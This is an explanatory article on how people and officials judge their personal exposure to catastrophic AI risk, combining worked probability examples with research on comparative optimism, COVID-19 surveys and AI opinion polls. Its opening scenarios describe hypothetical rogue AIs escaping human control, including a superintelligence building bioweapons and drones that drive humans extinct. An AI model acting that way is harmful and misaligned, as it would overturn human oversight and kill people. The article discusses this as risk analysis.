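# How people and officials judge their personal exposure to catastrophic AI risk

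## What does it mean to judge your own exposure to an AI catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. The term covers both AI that people misuse and AI that nobody can control anymore, but not job losses, fraud or faked videos, which people are more likely to have encountered. Personal exposure is the chance that such a catastrophe harms a particular person. Someone can think a catastrophe is fairly likely but her own exposure is low, or the reverse, and how much she worries is a separate question.

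Psychologists have long studied how people judge their exposure to ordinary dangers such as illness and car crashes. People tend to expect the harm to happen to others, and to rely on experts about dangers they cannot check themselves. Either habit might carry over to AI. But some AI catastrophes would harm everyone, so no one could be right to expect the harm to happen only to others.

### Three scenarios

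*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could help a small group start a deadly epidemic even if the group lacked the training to do it alone. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper argues that a similar group could do far more damage than the cult did if it had AI guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading the result. If the outbreak killed a tenth of the world's population, it would be among the worst events in history, but nine in ten people would survive it.

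According to the same paper, AI also makes it easier for terrorists to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In an extreme case, attackers would use AI to find flaws in the software behind a country's power grid and water supply, and keep both down for a whole winter. Patients on ventilators would die first, then people without heat or clean water. A household with a well and a wood stove would do much better. Most cyberattacks do far less damage, and an outage would count as catastrophic in the sense used here only if it lasted long enough, over a wide enough area, to kill on a mass scale.

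The last scenario involves no human attacker. Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), use "rogue AIs" for systems that pursue goals against human interests. If such a system were more intelligent than people and they could not steer it, they would have lost control of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks a fictitious case into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, meaning that it far outdoes humans. The event is that this AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The system only has to be competent enough to make plans and carry them out; it need not intend the outcome in any human sense. According to the paper, discussions of sudden loss of control produce few concrete scenarios because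 the people involved concentrate on keeping AI from becoming superintelligent, or on aligning it with human preferences if it does. A newcomer who tries to imagine this danger therefore has fewer concrete scenarios to draw on than for an epidemic or a blackout.

The epidemic and the blackout are selective catastrophes, which harm some people and spare others. Extinction is a shared-fate catastrophe because it harms everyone alive, so no one is safer than anyone else.

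Loss of control can't always be grouped with extinction, though. Axios (2026), in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, quotes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. Christiano expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence it builds without more robust alignment, and adds, "If that happens then most people could die." That wording allows for survivors, so a reader may still imagine being one of them, though this becomes less likely as the share of people who die grows. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that less violent losses of control pose similarly existential risks. Everyone might stay alive but have no further say in what happens to them, a harm they would all share without any increase in their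 chance of dying. A figure for personal exposure therefore means little unless it specifies the harm. The calculations below use death because it is the easiest harm to count.

### One person's risk, worked through

For a single kind of event, personal exposure is a product of two chances:

P(harmed by the event) = P(event) × P(harmed | event)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that the harm reaches this person if the event happens. If several events could cause the harm and no two of them can happen together, the person's total chance of harm is the sum of the products for each event.

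In this example with invented numbers, AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction within a woman's lifetime and a 5% chance of causing a selective catastrophe that kills one person in ten. At most one of the two occurs. Extinction would certainly kill her, so it adds the full 2% to her risk. The selective catastrophe adds 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Her total risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is therefore 2.5%.

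She could be more hopeful in two ways. She might think she is half as vulnerable as other people, perhaps because she lives far from any city. Or she might think she is as vulnerable as anyone but doubt that AI will ever drive humanity extinct.

| Her view | Risk from extinction | Risk from the selective catastrophe | Her total risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As vulnerable as other people | 2% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 2.5% |
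| Half as vulnerable as other people | 2% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 2.25% |
| As vulnerable as others, but extinction has only a 0.2% chance | 0.2% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 0.7% |

If she thinks she is half as vulnerable to the selective catastrophe, which is a large claim to make about oneself, her total falls by a tenth. Even if she believed it could not harm her, her total would still be 2%. Doubting extinction lowers her original total by nearly three quarters.

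Psychologists would describe the two moves differently. Comparative optimism means judging one's own risk to be lower than that of similar other people. Absolute optimism means judging a risk to be lower than it is, for oneself or for everyone. Comparative optimism has little room where fate is shared, since it can act only on the selective part of the danger. If people do play down their exposure to AI catastrophe, doubt about the event itself can do most of the work. (Whether such doubt deserves the name of optimism depends on the evidence about extinction, and an invented 2% is no evidence. A person who says 0.2% may simply be right.)

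The result depends on how the risk is divided between extinction and selective events. If the extinction risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, her total risk is 0.6%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from selective events. Thinking herself half as vulnerable to those events lowers the total to 0.35%, a cut of more than 40%. Comparative optimism can therefore greatly reduce the estimate of someone who thinks of AI catastrophe mainly as terrorism with better tools, but it can barely change the estimate of someone who thinks of it mainly as extinction.

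People can also easily come to doubt the event itself, because the chance of extinction is a product of several chances. Christiano's warning applies if people build superintelligence without better alignment. An overall figure also depends on how likely people are to build such a system, how likely they are to lose control of it if they do, and how likely everyone is to die if they lose control. With invented numbers again, 50% × 20% × 20% gives the 2% of the example. Halving each of the three, which looks like ordinary caution at any single step, gives 0.25%. A person can therefore come close to dismissing extinction without making any single estimate that seems dismissive. Similarly, someone a little more alarmed at every step will end up much more alarmed overall.

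### A floor under the estimate

A person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance that AI causes human extinction within her lifetime, because that extinction would kill her too. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction in her lifetime and a 1% chance of killing her is contradicting herself.

This test is fairly weak because it checks only whether a person's estimates are coherent, not whether they are accurate. Someone who puts both chances at zero passes, as does someone who puts both at 90%. The rule also applies only to extinction. Many published estimates concern something broader, such as an "existential catastrophe", which can include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. A person can give such a catastrophe a 10% chance and their own death from AI a 3% chance without contradiction.

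The words "within her lifetime" matter because questions about extinction often name a date, and a person may die of something else first. If the chance of extinction over the next 75 years is 2%, spread evenly (an invented figure, like the others), a woman of 80 with ten years left to live faces a risk of about 0.27%, while a woman of 20 with 65 years left faces about 1.7%. If the older woman says that AI might destroy humanity but will probably never affect her, she is not necessarily in denial, because her age alone explains most of the gap between humanity's risk and her own.

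That difference would almost disappear if the whole 2% risk fell within the next five years, because both women would face nearly all of it. A person's estimate of her own exposure therefore depends on how soon she expects dangerous AI as well as how likely she thinks the danger is. Two people can agree on the chance of extinction this century and reasonably disagree about their own risk.

The time horizon also changes how large the AI risk looks beside a person's other risks of death. Over a long enough period, the chance of dying from another cause approaches certainty, and a 2% AI risk looks small in comparison. But a healthy 25-year-old is unlikely to die of other causes in the next ten years, so a 2% AI risk in that decade would rank among the larger threats to her life. Mortality tables count people who have died, whereas an estimate of AI extinction concerns something that has never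 happened. That is a reason to be less confident in the AI estimate, which could be too high or too low.

### Familiar hazards and novel ones

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the standard account of what makes a hazard feel familiar or strange. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether science understands it, and whether it kills many at once. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind correlated ratings, reduced most of the pattern to two dimensions.

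Slovic called the first dimension dread. A hazard scores high on it when people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, capable of killing on a huge scale, and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest. He called the second dimension unknown risk. It is low for hazards that people can observe and have lived with for years, and high for those they judge new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show their harm. A hazard can score high on one dimension and low on the other. Respondents rated microwave ovens as rather unknown but hardly dreadful, while bicycles scored low on both dimensions and genetic technology fairly high on both. Laypeople's judgements of how risky a hazard was and how strictly government should regulate it depended most on dread. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths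 per year much more closely.

Slovic's 1987 map of hazards did not include AI, so placing the three scenarios on it requires inference. All three would probably rate high on dread, but they differ more on the unknown dimension. Almost every adult alive today has lived through a pandemic, and most have lived through a power cut, so if AI contributed to either, only the cause would be unfamiliar. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI that threatened humanity. But the technology itself is now familiar. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to draft emails and help with homework, and this may make them feel more at ease about dangers that have little to do with those chatbots.

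Familiarity also affects which part of their risk people can estimate. For a known hazard, they have death counts and some idea of who the victims were, so they can compare themselves with those victims. Comparative optimism, which researchers have found for many familiar hazards, relies on this comparison. A novel hazard has no past victims, and the open question is whether the event will happen at all.

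Axios observes that inside an AI lab a "p(doom)" of 10% (slang for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison fairly conveys the size of the number but misleads about exposure, because a nervous passenger can stay on the ground, while nobody can opt out of an extinction. Survey respondents who put the chance of extinction at several per cent are therefore also saying something about their own risk, whether or not they realize it.

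### The two questions an official faces

Officials (elected politicians, civil servants, military officers and regulators who judge risks on behalf of others) are exposed to AI catastrophe like anybody else. They also have to judge the exposure of the people they answer for, which can differ from their own. In a selective catastrophe, a minister may have a shelter, a protected power supply and an early dose of a vaccine, while the average voter has none of these.

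Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), distinguish the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity, and warn that people may dismiss improbable events as unrealistic even when the severity is extreme. From a purely selfish standpoint, severity beyond one's own death doesn't matter, because a person who dies along with eight billion others loses no more of her own life than one who dies alone in a car crash. Hardly anyone is that selfish, and officials have no right to be, because their job is to limit how many other people die.

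If the minister's country has ten million people and faces the invented risks from before, expected deaths are 250,000, or 2.5% of the population, with 200,000 from extinction and 50,000 from the selective catastrophe. Her precautions, if they worked perfectly, would lower her personal risk from 2.5% to 2% and leave the public's unchanged. She would misjudge the public's risk only if she assumed that everyone was as well protected as she is, and she would then miss the 50,000 deaths from the selective catastrophe. But if she wrongly put the chance of extinction at 0.2%, her estimate of her own risk would fall to 0.2% and her estimate of the country's expected deaths to 70,000, and nothing about her privileged position would alert her to the mistake.

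## Do people believe familiar disasters will strike others first?

People usually say so. Since 1980, psychologists have asked people how their own chances of cancer, car crashes and divorce compare with those of their peers, and people have typically answered that their peers are at greater risk. A whole group cannot be safer than its own average, so researchers took these answers as evidence of bias. Since 2011, they have also had to consider a rival explanation, that people could give the same answers without being optimistic.

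### Two ways to measure the gap

The psychologist Neil Weinstein started this line of research with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how much their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. Some of the events were pleasant, such as owning a home or living past eighty, and others were unpleasant, such as divorce or a drinking problem. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. If there were no real tendency, results that lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand studies. (That makes the effect hard to put down to luck, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect was.)

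Weinstein used the direct method, which puts the comparison in a single question. In the version that later became standard, people rate their risk against the average person's on a scale from -3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In the indirect method, people rate their own risk and somebody else's in separate questions, and the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. McColl, Debin and colleagues (2021), in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, prefer the indirect method because critics suspect that people answering the single question think mostly about themselves.

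According to *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, the gap between how people see their own risk and how they see other people's grows as events become rarer if they compare the two directly, but shrinks if they judge each risk separately. Invented numbers can illustrate the second pattern. Someone who always thinks her risk is half the average will report a gap of 20 percentage points for a misfortune that strikes 40% of people, and a gap of one point for a misfortune that strikes 2%. A researcher who studies a rare disaster could therefore find a large bias or hardly any, depending on the questionnaire.

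Neither method shows whether people underestimate the danger itself. To find that out, researchers have to compare people's estimates with what actually happens. McColl and colleagues recount that during the 2003 SARS outbreak, Canadian and Chinese respondents thought they were less likely than others to catch the disease, yet still put the risk of infection far above its actual prevalence.

### Why people might think themselves safer

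People who believe they can control a danger tend to show more comparative optimism about it. A popular explanation is that the sense of control causes the optimism, as when a driver feels safe because she is at the wheel. But Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002) found in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* that direct tests had failed to support control as the cause. In a study by Hoorens and Smits, participants thought they had more control than other people over important outcomes and faced less risk. The two beliefs were uncorrelated, so those who most exaggerated their control were not especially likely to feel safest.

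People who have some control over a risk may also have good reason to rate their own risk as below average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, point out that the average risk of lung cancer is an average over smokers and non-smokers. A non-smoker who rates her risk as below average is correctly taking her own behavior into account.

Another explanation is that people who are asked to compare themselves with others mostly ignore the others. In one study that Shepperd and colleagues describe, students rated how content they were compared with the average student, and then rated their own contentment and the average student's separately. Their comparative ratings closely followed their ratings of their own contentment, but were unrelated to their ratings of the average student's. If people judge risk in the same way, a man who knows that lightning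 is unlikely to hit him will say he is less likely than average to be hit, although the average person is just as safe. If this egocentric account is right, people should also be too pessimistic about their chances of rare good fortune, because they know it probably won't come to them and overlook that it probably won't come to anyone else either. Experimenters have found cases of this comparative pessimism, which a general wish to feel safe cannot easily explain.

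The "average person" is also a vague figure, and people may picture someone unusually careless, such as a reckless driver when asked about car accidents. Weinstein found more comparative optimism among participants he had prompted to imagine a typical victim. Perloff and Fetzer asked people to compare themselves with a friend of their choice, and participants chose a different friend for each misfortune, generally one who was vulnerable to it. Price, Smith and Lench report in *The Effect of Target Group Size on Risk Judgments and Comparative Optimism* that comparative optimism disappeared when participants had to use their closest friend, a parent or a sibling. In five experiments, Price and colleagues showed students groups of various sizes, as photographs or stick figures. The larger the group, the more at risk students judged its average member to be, and the safer they thought themselves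 by comparison. Regan, Snyder and Kassin, however, found about as much comparative optimism towards a close friend as towards a stranger, perhaps because their sample was too small to show the difference.

The remaining explanation is wishful thinking, which is probably what most people mean by "optimism". Some evidence supports it. Students who found the idea of divorce especially distressing were less likely to expect one, and people who considered a disease serious were more likely to rate their own chances of getting it as below average. But if wishful thinking drove these judgements, people should see the worst outcomes as the least likely. In two of their experiments, Harris and colleagues found that participants instead overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

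People may also claim to be safer than they privately believe they are. In two studies, drivers who expected researchers to test their skills rated those skills more modestly than drivers who expected no test. They may have been more honest because the test could expose them, or they may have been trying to avoid disappointment.

Shepperd and colleagues think these causes operate together. In an earlier review, Shepperd concluded that the gap arises mainly because people overestimate others' risk, and less because of how they estimate their own. Much of the research fits this conclusion, which phrases such as "the illusion of invulnerability" tend to obscure.

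### How a group can look biased when everyone is right

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, objected to Weinstein's method, arguing that perfectly unbiased people could produce the same results for statistical reasons.

Imagine a disease that will strike 5 people in 100, and suppose that all 100 already know their fate. The five who will fall ill circle +3, the highest answer on the scale. The other 95 know that they are a little safer than the average person, whose risk is 5%, so they circle -1. The group's mean is

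(5 × 3 + 95 × (-1)) / 100 = -0.8

A researcher would read the average of -0.8 as comparative optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. For the average to be zero, each of the five would have to answer +19 to balance the 95 answers of -1, but the scale stops at +3. Harris and Hahn call this problem scale attenuation. An earlier study provides some experimental support, as it found less comparative optimism on a scale from -100 to +100 than on one from -4 to +4.

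Even with a longer scale, small samples can bias the results. They contain too few victims of a rare misfortune more often than too many, so the people who could truthfully report an above-average risk are often missing. If a disease strikes 6% of the population and a sample of 100 includes only five future patients, the mean rating falls from -0.76 to -0.8 for that reason alone.

The indirect method has a subtler problem too, because people's guesses about rare events contain errors. A probability cannot fall below zero, so these errors push the average guess up towards the middle of the scale. In an invented example, a disease strikes 10% of people but everyone thinks it strikes 20%. Of those who will get it, 80% have a family history of the disease, compared with 20% of those who won't. People who reason correctly from the mistaken 20% will put their own risk at 50% if they have a family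 history and at about 6% if they don't. Since 26% of people have a family history, the average estimate of personal risk is about 17%, which is well above the true 10% but below the 20% that everyone assigns to the average person. The group is too pessimistic about the disease and still appears comparatively optimistic, as the respondents did during SARS.

These effects can arise without perfect foresight, as long as people have some information that sets their own risk apart from the average and use it sensibly. If they have no such information, they should all answer zero on the direct scale, and the artefact disappears.

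Weinstein's students were also optimistic about pleasant events, which seems to count against the statistical explanation. Most people never experience a rare pleasant event, so the artefact should make a group look pessimistic about it. Harris and colleagues answer that Weinstein's pleasant events, such as owning a home, were not rare. When they asked about pleasant events of varying frequency, participants rated their chances of owning a home well above other people's, with a mean of +1.28, according to the corrected table in *Correction* (2017). Participants estimated that about 72% of people would own one. They rated their chances of living past ninety below other people's, with a mean of -0.45, and estimated that only about 23% of people would live that long. Across five experiments that controlled for the statistical problems, Harris and colleagues found no comparative optimism. The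 egocentric account predicts much the same pattern, so the table is evidence against wishful thinking but doesn't prove that people compare themselves with others correctly.

Another reply is that the objection concerns group averages. It doesn't explain the error of a student who expects an A and gets a C, or of people who regularly underestimate how long a task will take them, because the outcome shows that their forecast was wrong. Some experiments are also hard to explain by arithmetic alone. Harris, Middleton and Joiner asked students about their own risk, then about a typical student at their own university and one at a similar university. The students rated the typical student at their own university as more at risk than themselves only if they judged that student before the one from elsewhere. Question order doesn't change how common a misfortune is or what people know about themselves,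 so some of the gap must come from how people think about the comparison. However, the gap is unlikely to reflect a deep conviction of safety, since changing the order can remove it.

### Whether people learn more from good news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, proposed that people stay too optimistic despite contrary facts because they take in good news more readily than bad. Their experiment was small, with 19 participants aged 19 to 27, according to Scientific American. Participants estimated their chances of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as various diseases or being the victim of a crime. The researchers then told them the average probability of each event and asked for a new estimate. Participants revised their estimates more when an event was less likely than they had thought than when it was more likely.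 This effect appeared in 15 of the 19 participants (79%).

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Shah and colleagues called the pattern a statistical artefact. They judged people's revisions against Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a general probability with evidence about a particular case. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), Garrett and Sharot illustrate one part of the problem with a person who thinks she has a 10% chance of being robbed and someone like her has a 40% chance. She then learns that the true figure for someone like her is 30%. The original method counts this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, even though she has learned that robbery is rarer than she believed. By her original estimates, her odds of being robbed (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were a sixth of the average. If she keeps that ratio,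 her new estimate should be about 6.7%. The original method would therefore make a perfectly rational person look as if she had ignored bad news.

Garrett and Sharot replied that two earlier studies had asked participants for both figures, and that the asymmetry remained when the researchers sorted good news from bad correctly. In data from 32 people, they also found that participants departed further from Bayes' theorem after bad news than after good. The challengers' experiments had found a pessimistic asymmetry for pleasant events, but most of the events in them were uncommon, and Garrett and Sharot showed by simulation that a list of mostly uncommon events can produce such an asymmetry by itself. In a new experiment with everyday events whose probabilities centred on 50%, they found optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* likewise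 found the asymmetry in people's revisions but not in simulated rational ones.

In 2022 Burton, Shah, Harris and Hahn reported that people also revise their estimates unevenly for neutral events, which they neither hope for nor fear much. This would suggest that the method creates the asymmetry, not people's wishes. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no difference between upward and downward revisions. About a quarter of the trials that participants rated as neutral would have changed category under the stricter way of sorting the news. Excluding those trials did not change the result, but a quarter is a high share for a problem that Garrett and Sharot had described in 2017 as affecting few trials.

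Defenders of the effect have answered the specific criticisms fairly well, though much of the defence comes from researchers who helped establish it. Either way, the experiment can't be applied to an unprecedented disaster, because the researcher needs a known frequency to reveal.

### COVID-19

*Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* (Sætrevik and Bjørkheim, 2022) reports a survey of 4,083 people, a nationally representative sample, in March 2020, during the first weeks of Norway's pandemic lockdown. On a five-point scale, respondents gave their own risk of infection that year an average rating of 2.91 and an average adult's risk 3.42. The difference is about half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread of the answers. Since the sample represented the country, the two ratings should have been close if people had judged accurately.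 The survey can't show whether respondents underestimated their own risk or overestimated the average adult's.

McColl and colleagues measured both absolute and comparative optimism in a survey of 12,378 people in France, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, at three points between mid-February and early April 2020. As the epidemic grew, absolute optimism fell while comparative optimism rose, and the pattern was similar in all four countries. McColl and colleagues conclude that people became more accurate about their own risk but overestimated the risk to others, which agrees with Shepperd's view of where the gap comes from. The respondents were volunteers who already reported their symptoms to a flu-monitoring network every week, so they may have followed news about infection more closely than other people.

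Respondents who thought themselves safer than average took fewer precautions. Some of the gap could still come from people who have good reason to feel safer because they wash their hands and stay at home, but that explanation does not fit these results very well.

In a Texas study, *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021) calculated clinical risk scores for 492 people from their age, health and medical conditions. People with high scores accepted that they would probably become sicker if they caught the virus, but thought themselves less likely to catch it. This held after the researchers accounted for factors such as household size and exposure at work. These people were also less distressed by the pandemic and had travelled more recently within Texas, so greater caution does not obviously explain their confidence. The study compared their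 beliefs with their medical vulnerability, not with later infections, so some of them may have been right.

People can admit that a disaster would be terrible for them and still feel fairly safe if they doubt it will reach them. Researchers would miss this sense of safety if they surveyed people only about how badly a disaster would affect them.

People do not always think an epidemic is less likely to affect them than others. McColl and colleagues note that 58% of participants in a British study by Rudisill showed no such comparative optimism during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. De Zwart and colleagues asked people about a hypothetical future outbreak of SARS and found a pessimistic bias towards a new risk that participants saw as uncontrollable.

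### What changes the gap, and what changes behaviour

Telling people the average risk can stop them from rating their own risk as below average, but it doesn't necessarily make them more worried about themselves. Rothman, Klein and Weinstein gave some participants the average person's true risk of various misfortunes, and gave others a figure that was 50% too low or 50% too high. Participants' estimates of their own risk moved with the figure they received. Those who saw the low figure gave lower personal estimates than those who saw the true one, but still placed themselves above the false average, so they showed no comparative optimism as researchers usually measure it.

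Other experimenters tried to change drivers' behavior by leading them to believe they were more likely than average to cause an accident. The drivers then reported stronger intentions to take precautions and use public transport. But people don't always act on their intentions, and these drivers faced a danger they could reduce by themselves.

During the pandemic, the connection between perceived personal risk and behaviour was weaker than health campaigns often assume. In Norway, people who saw more risk were only slightly more likely to comply with infection control measures. Sætrevik and Bjørkheim had expected optimistic people to comply less, but found that they complied slightly more. Believing that the measures protected other people explained much more of the variation in compliance, although this result came from an exploratory analysis. The same respondents worried more about infection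 in their families (an average of 3.74 out of five) than about their own (2.74). This difference need not be a bias, since a family contains several people and often someone old, but it does show that concern about a disaster can far exceed concern for oneself.

### Hazards that whole populations share

In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook distinguished personal judgements of risk, which are about one's own chance of harm, from societal judgements, which are about how common or serious a danger is for a community or country. They argued that news reports influence societal judgements much more readily than personal ones. For example, someone who reads an article about burglary can come to believe that the city has become dangerous yet feel no less safe at home.

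For burglary, there is nothing contradictory about this. A shared-fate catastrophe would leave little room between the two judgements.

People can be optimistic about their own risk even when a danger seems to cover a whole area. After reports of hazardous levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, Weinstein, Klotz and Sandman surveyed residents of the affected parts of the United States. The residents thought they were less at risk than their neighbours. Radon levels differ from house to house, so each household could hope that its own level was low.

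National surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication have long found that more Americans expect global warming to harm future generations than expect it to harm them personally. Much of this gap may be accurate, since a retired person in a rich, temperate country probably will suffer less than a child born on a low-lying coast in 2050. To show optimism bias, researchers would have to compare people's expectations for themselves with their expectations for others of the same age, location and similar wealth.

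Nuclear war could be either kind of catastrophe. In a limited exchange, someone on a remote farm would be safer than someone in a capital city, and could say so without bias. In a war that destroyed agriculture across the world, the farm would offer much less protection. Asking people only whether they are safer than average would then reveal little about how much danger they see, because they could truthfully answer "no" whether they thought the chance of war was 1% or 50%.

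The proposed causes of comparative optimism would also have little effect in such a war. People could not picture the typical victim as careless, because everyone would be a victim, and they would have little personal information to distinguish their own risk from other people's. They would have no control over the event either, and Shepperd and colleagues cite work by Peeters and others that finds widespread comparative pessimism only for uncontrollable events. But the experiments behind these explanations used illnesses, accidents and other misfortunes that harm only some people, so applying the explanations to a catastrophe that harms everyone is an inference.

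## Do people believe AI will harm others more than themselves?

Many people believe AI will harm others more than themselves, at least when surveyed about jobs or about harm in general. The gap between the harm they expect for others and for themselves is wide in some polls and tiny in others, depending largely on the question. None of these polls compares people's own risk from an AI catastrophe with other people's. A gap by itself also does not show that anyone is mistaken.

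### Small differences in Poland

In September and October 2025, researchers at SWPS University in Warsaw surveyed 1,029 Polish adults online. The sample resembled the population in sex, age, education and place of residence. Participants rated how likely the development of AI was to negatively affect people's work or private lives in the coming months or years, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain). They gave separate ratings for "you or your closest" (meaning family and friends), an average person in their city, an average citizen of their country and an average person in the world.

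Participants saw more risk for others, and the further away the others were, the more risk they saw.

| Person compared with "you or your closest" | Extra risk (points out of 100) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in one's city | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Average citizen of one's country | 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Average person in the world | 3.72 | 0.35 |

The effect size is each gap divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Even the effect sizes reported here may overstate the gaps, because they imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is low for opinions on a 100-point scale. It is probably low because the statistical model had already accounted for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Women's ratings averaged 4.87 points higher than men's, whoever the question was about, so a participant's sex made more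 difference than whether the question concerned their own circle or the average person in the world.

Paweł Muniak, the psychologist who wrote the survey report, interprets this pattern as unrealistic optimism. In Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, he says that when the future is uncertain, people often think in ways that protect their sense of security. He also warns in the report that people who see AI as a problem for others may put off preparing for it. That worry is reasonable, but the survey's four questions did not cover whether people had delayed preparing or, despite the article's title, whether AI would replace anyone at work.

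The comparison with the average Polish citizen best supports his reading. As in the Norwegian pandemic survey, the sample represented the country, so the average rating for oneself should match the rating for the average citizen. The sample didn't represent the world, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to the average person in the world, where the gap was widest. Poles might really be safer than that person because their labour laws are stronger, or less safe because more of them do office work that AI can take over. The 3.72-point gap therefore can't be counted as an error without better information about the rest of the world.

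Even the comparison within Poland is hard to interpret, because the question about oneself also covers family and friends. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of harming any one person, and a participant thinks of herself and four people close to her. If their risks are independent, the chance that AI harms at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Participants who took the question literally should have rated this risk far above the average citizen's. They rated it slightly lower, so they may be much more optimistic about themselves than the small gap suggests. Or they may have thought of "people like us" rather than adding up the risks, in which case their optimism is as slight as the ratings suggest.

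The share of people who report harm from AI could depend on whether a survey asks only about them or also about people close to them. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to the labour market?* (Badora, 2026) reports a survey of 1,041 Polish adults from May 2026. In it, 2.2% said they had lost their job or had less work because of AI, and 3.1% said this had happened to a relative or close friend. If no one belonged to both groups, 5.3% had been affected themselves or had someone close to them who was, more than twice the share who had been affected themselves.

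The order of the questions is another possible cause. SWPS University lists them from the nearest person to the furthest. If participants answered them in that order, some may have made each rating slightly higher than the last because they thought the ratings were supposed to rise.

Age, education and job status made no detectable difference to the pattern. According to the report, this suggests that people generally judge risks to be lower for themselves than for others, whatever their circumstances. The 298 pensioners offer some support for this, since few of them have a job to lose, yet their answers followed much the same pattern as those of the 533 people in work. But the survey included only 64 students and 134 people who were not working, studying or retired. The overall gaps were one to four points, so tests on groups this small could easily miss real differences.

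The survey question also covered any negative effect on work or private life, from a convincing scam call to the loss of a career. A participant who expected only a nuisance could truthfully answer 100, and her answer wouldn't show how likely she thought AI was to kill her.

### More concern for society than for oneself

The gap is wider when researchers ask people how concerned they are. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. Participants rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Of these participants, 43% were more concerned for society, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and 54% gave both the same rating. About 55% expressed high concern about society, compared with 35% about their own lives.

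People can be more concerned about AI's effect on others than on themselves without comparative optimism, the belief that their own risk is lower, because concern isn't the same as probability. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of taking any given worker's job, including her own. In a workforce of 160 million, she would expect eight million lost jobs, and she has good reason to be more concerned about those than about her own one-in-twenty chance. Concern can also be low when the probability is high, as with a man who expects to lose his job but plans to retire next year anyway.

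Some harms also fall mainly on society. After the two general questions, participants rated 16 specific worries, and the top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. A person who never believes a faked video still lives in a country where other people vote on the strength of one. (She may also be too sure that she is never fooled. In July 2026 the economist George Ford drew attention to a long line of research, going back to 1983, in which people say that persuasive or harmful messages influence others more than themselves.)

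Participants who rated one of the 16 worries highly also tended to rate the others highly. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation, so a participant's answer about one danger partly reflected how uneasy AI made them feel overall. Travis M. also found that longer descriptions with vivid examples barely changed the ratings. The 203 participants who read them scored 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the 200 who read one-sentence definitions, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants were estimating risk, one might expect the added detail to have had more effect, although they may already have been familiar with it.

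Three of the worries concern risks that are close to catastrophic: autonomous weapons (ranked sixth), the gradual handover of control to AI (seventh) and superintelligence (thirteenth). The long description of superintelligence warned that it "could mean the end of all life on earth", and average concern about it was still above the middle of the scale. But participants gave each of these dangers a single rating, so the study can't show whether the gap between self and society also exists for them.

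### Other people's jobs

The most familiar gap concerns jobs. In a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten US adults said AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected an increase, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the next 20 years in a June poll and found that 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

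Far fewer workers expect to lose their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In an earlier Gallup poll, 18% thought their current job was very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years (Fortune, 2026).

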